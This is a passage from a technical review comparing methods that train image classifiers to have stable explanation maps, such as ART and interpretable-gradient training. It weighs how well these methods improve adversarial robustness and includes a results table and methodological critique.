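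$$\max_\delta\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|\;\le\;2\max_\delta\|g(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\|+\varepsilon .$$

If the map stays within 0.1 of the image everywhere, for example, it can change by at most $0.2+\varepsilon$.

The explanation loss uses angles instead of distances. It is low when the image forms a small angle with the gradient of the correct class's score and a larger angle with the gradient of the highest-scoring wrong class's score. For each batch, the developer starts from a random perturbation, takes three gradient steps to maximise this loss, and trains on the resulting images with both the explanation loss and the ordinary classification loss.

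Singh and colleagues attacked Integrated Gradients maps at $\varepsilon=8$, aiming to change them as much as possible without changing the prediction, and measured how many top-ranked pixels stayed the same. They measured robust accuracy separately with forty-step PGD.

| Dataset and training | Top pixels unchanged | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normal | 40.3% | 95.3% | 0.0% |
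| CIFAR-10, PGD | 69.0% | 87.3% | 44.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ART | 92.9% | 89.8% | 37.6% |
| SVHN, normal | 60.4% | 95.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN, PGD | 39.7% | 92.8% | 50.1% |
| SVHN, ART | 61.4% | 95.5% | 43.6% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs), normal | 68.7% | 99.4% | 19.9% |
| GTSRB, PGD | 86.1% | 98.4% | 87.5% |
| GTSRB, ART | 92.0% | 98.5% | 84.7% |
| Flower, normal | 38.2% | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| Flower, PGD | 80.8% | 92.6% | 69.9% |
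| Flower, ART | 79.8% | 93.2% | 33.1% |

ART made networks far more robust than normal training did. Singh and colleagues call this comparable to adversarial training, which is fair for the traffic signs, but ART was more than six points behind on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On Flower, it had less than half the robust accuracy of PGD training. The two Flower networks had almost equally stable maps, so stability can't explain the difference in robust accuracy.

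On SVHN, PGD training made predictions more robust but explanations less stable. It raised robust accuracy by 50 points, but fewer of the top pixels stayed unchanged than with normal training.

Gradient masking is unlikely to explain ART's gains on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy fell only to 37.2% with 500 attack steps, and a gradient-free attack left it at 44.7%. When Singh and colleagues increased the weight of the explanation loss, explanations and predictions both became more robust, with gains levelling off above a weight of 0.75. This is better evidence than the table that the explanation term has an effect, because training used perturbed images at every weight.

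The term stabilises maps, but it is also partly a loss on the prediction, as with the class activation maps of Boopathy and colleagues. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the score for a class equals the dot product of the image and the gradient of that score. Aligning the correct class's gradient with the image and making the competing class's gradient less aligned with it therefore tends to push the two scores apart.

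### Training for interpretable gradients

In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) asked whether training a network to have interpretable gradients makes it robust. They trained the network so that its gradient was small and pointed in the same direction as a target map. The target maps came from an adversarially trained network, whose maps look more meaningful to people.

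Noack and colleagues start from the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the pixels. To first order, an attack $\delta$ succeeds only if $\|J\delta\|$ exceeds some threshold. A smaller Jacobian makes this harder, but a network with no sensitivity to its input can't classify anything. They conjecture that interpretable gradients are a good compromise, because they concentrate the network's limited sensitivity on features that small perturbations can't easily alter.

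On MNIST and CIFAR-10, their method improved robustness and did better than penalising the size of the Jacobian alone, so the direction of the gradient seems to matter too. Smoothing the targets with SmoothGrad helped further, especially against large perturbations. They take this as a sign that the student does more than copy a robust teacher.

The smoothed maps came from a network trained on adversarial examples, so the experiment doesn't show what interpretable gradients achieve without them. Noack and colleagues say they don't intend the method as a practical defence. The method also trains for interpretability, and an interpretable map needn't be stable. It is similarly unclear whether explanations were stable in the work of Ganz and colleagues, who got robustness from perceptually aligned gradients.

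### Why the studies disagree

Different baselines explain much of the disagreement. Singh and colleagues report a large gain over normal training, which leaves networks with almost no robustness. ART improves on this, but it also trains on images perturbed within the attacker's limit. Every SEP network also trained on PGD examples, so the explanation term had to improve robustness beyond adversarial training, and it usually didn't. ART was also less robust than PGD training on the datasets where its maps were more stable. The results are compatible if training on perturbed images provides most of the robustness and additional stability provides little.

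Whether a network counts as more or less stable can also depend on the type of explanation map. Bhusal and colleagues tried a median filter in place of the Gaussian one. Compared with PGD training without a filter, it improved the output-side measure on Fashion-MNIST from 13.12 to 10.01 for gradient maps but worsened it from 9.19 to 11.94 for Integrated Gradients.

Whether an explanation appears stable when the prediction changes can depend on how the explanation maps are compared. Boopathy and colleagues made adversarial examples that fooled a classifier while changing its class activation maps as little as possible. When they compared only the true class's maps, a stronger attacker could hide the change fairly easily. When they added up the absolute changes in the maps for both the true and the wrong class, the total stayed large even at higher perturbation limits. In one example, the attack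 kept the true class's map steady but changed the wrong class's map more than ordinary PGD did. Comparing only the true class's maps would have shown a stable explanation alongside a wrong prediction.

The attacks on explanations also differ, and the same networks can rank differently under random noise, an attack that changes the map in any direction, and an attack that pushes the map towards a chosen target. Chen, Huang and colleagues' final loss also depends on how far apart the maps were to begin with. Singh and colleagues avoid this by comparing a map with its own altered version.

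### What a correlation can show about the number of adversarial examples

Suppose a developer trains one network on no adversarial examples, a second on half a million and a third on five million. The networks trained on more adversarial examples will probably be more robust, and their explanation maps may also be more stable. If so, robustness and stability would be strongly correlated across the three networks because adversarial training caused both, even if stabilising a network's explanations beforehand didn't reduce the number of adversarial examples it needed.

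The lack of a correlation doesn't refute the ATEX claim either. Stable explanations might help early in adversarial training and make no difference by the end, when all the networks have had plenty of examples. Measurements on finished networks would not show the early benefit.

The SEP experiments show that comparing networks at the end of training reveals little about how many adversarial examples each one needs. Chen, Huang and colleagues also trained a small network for 50 passes instead of 25, apparently the one with changes penalised, since the accuracies after 25 passes are identical. The extra passes doubled the number of adversarial examples, adding 1.25 million, and raised robust accuracy from 35.25% to 35.94%. On 10,000 test images, the standard error of each accuracy is about half a point, so chance alone could produce a difference as large as this gain. The penalised and ordinary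 networks were 0.14 points apart after 25 passes, so either could need several hundred thousand fewer examples than the other to reach the same accuracy.
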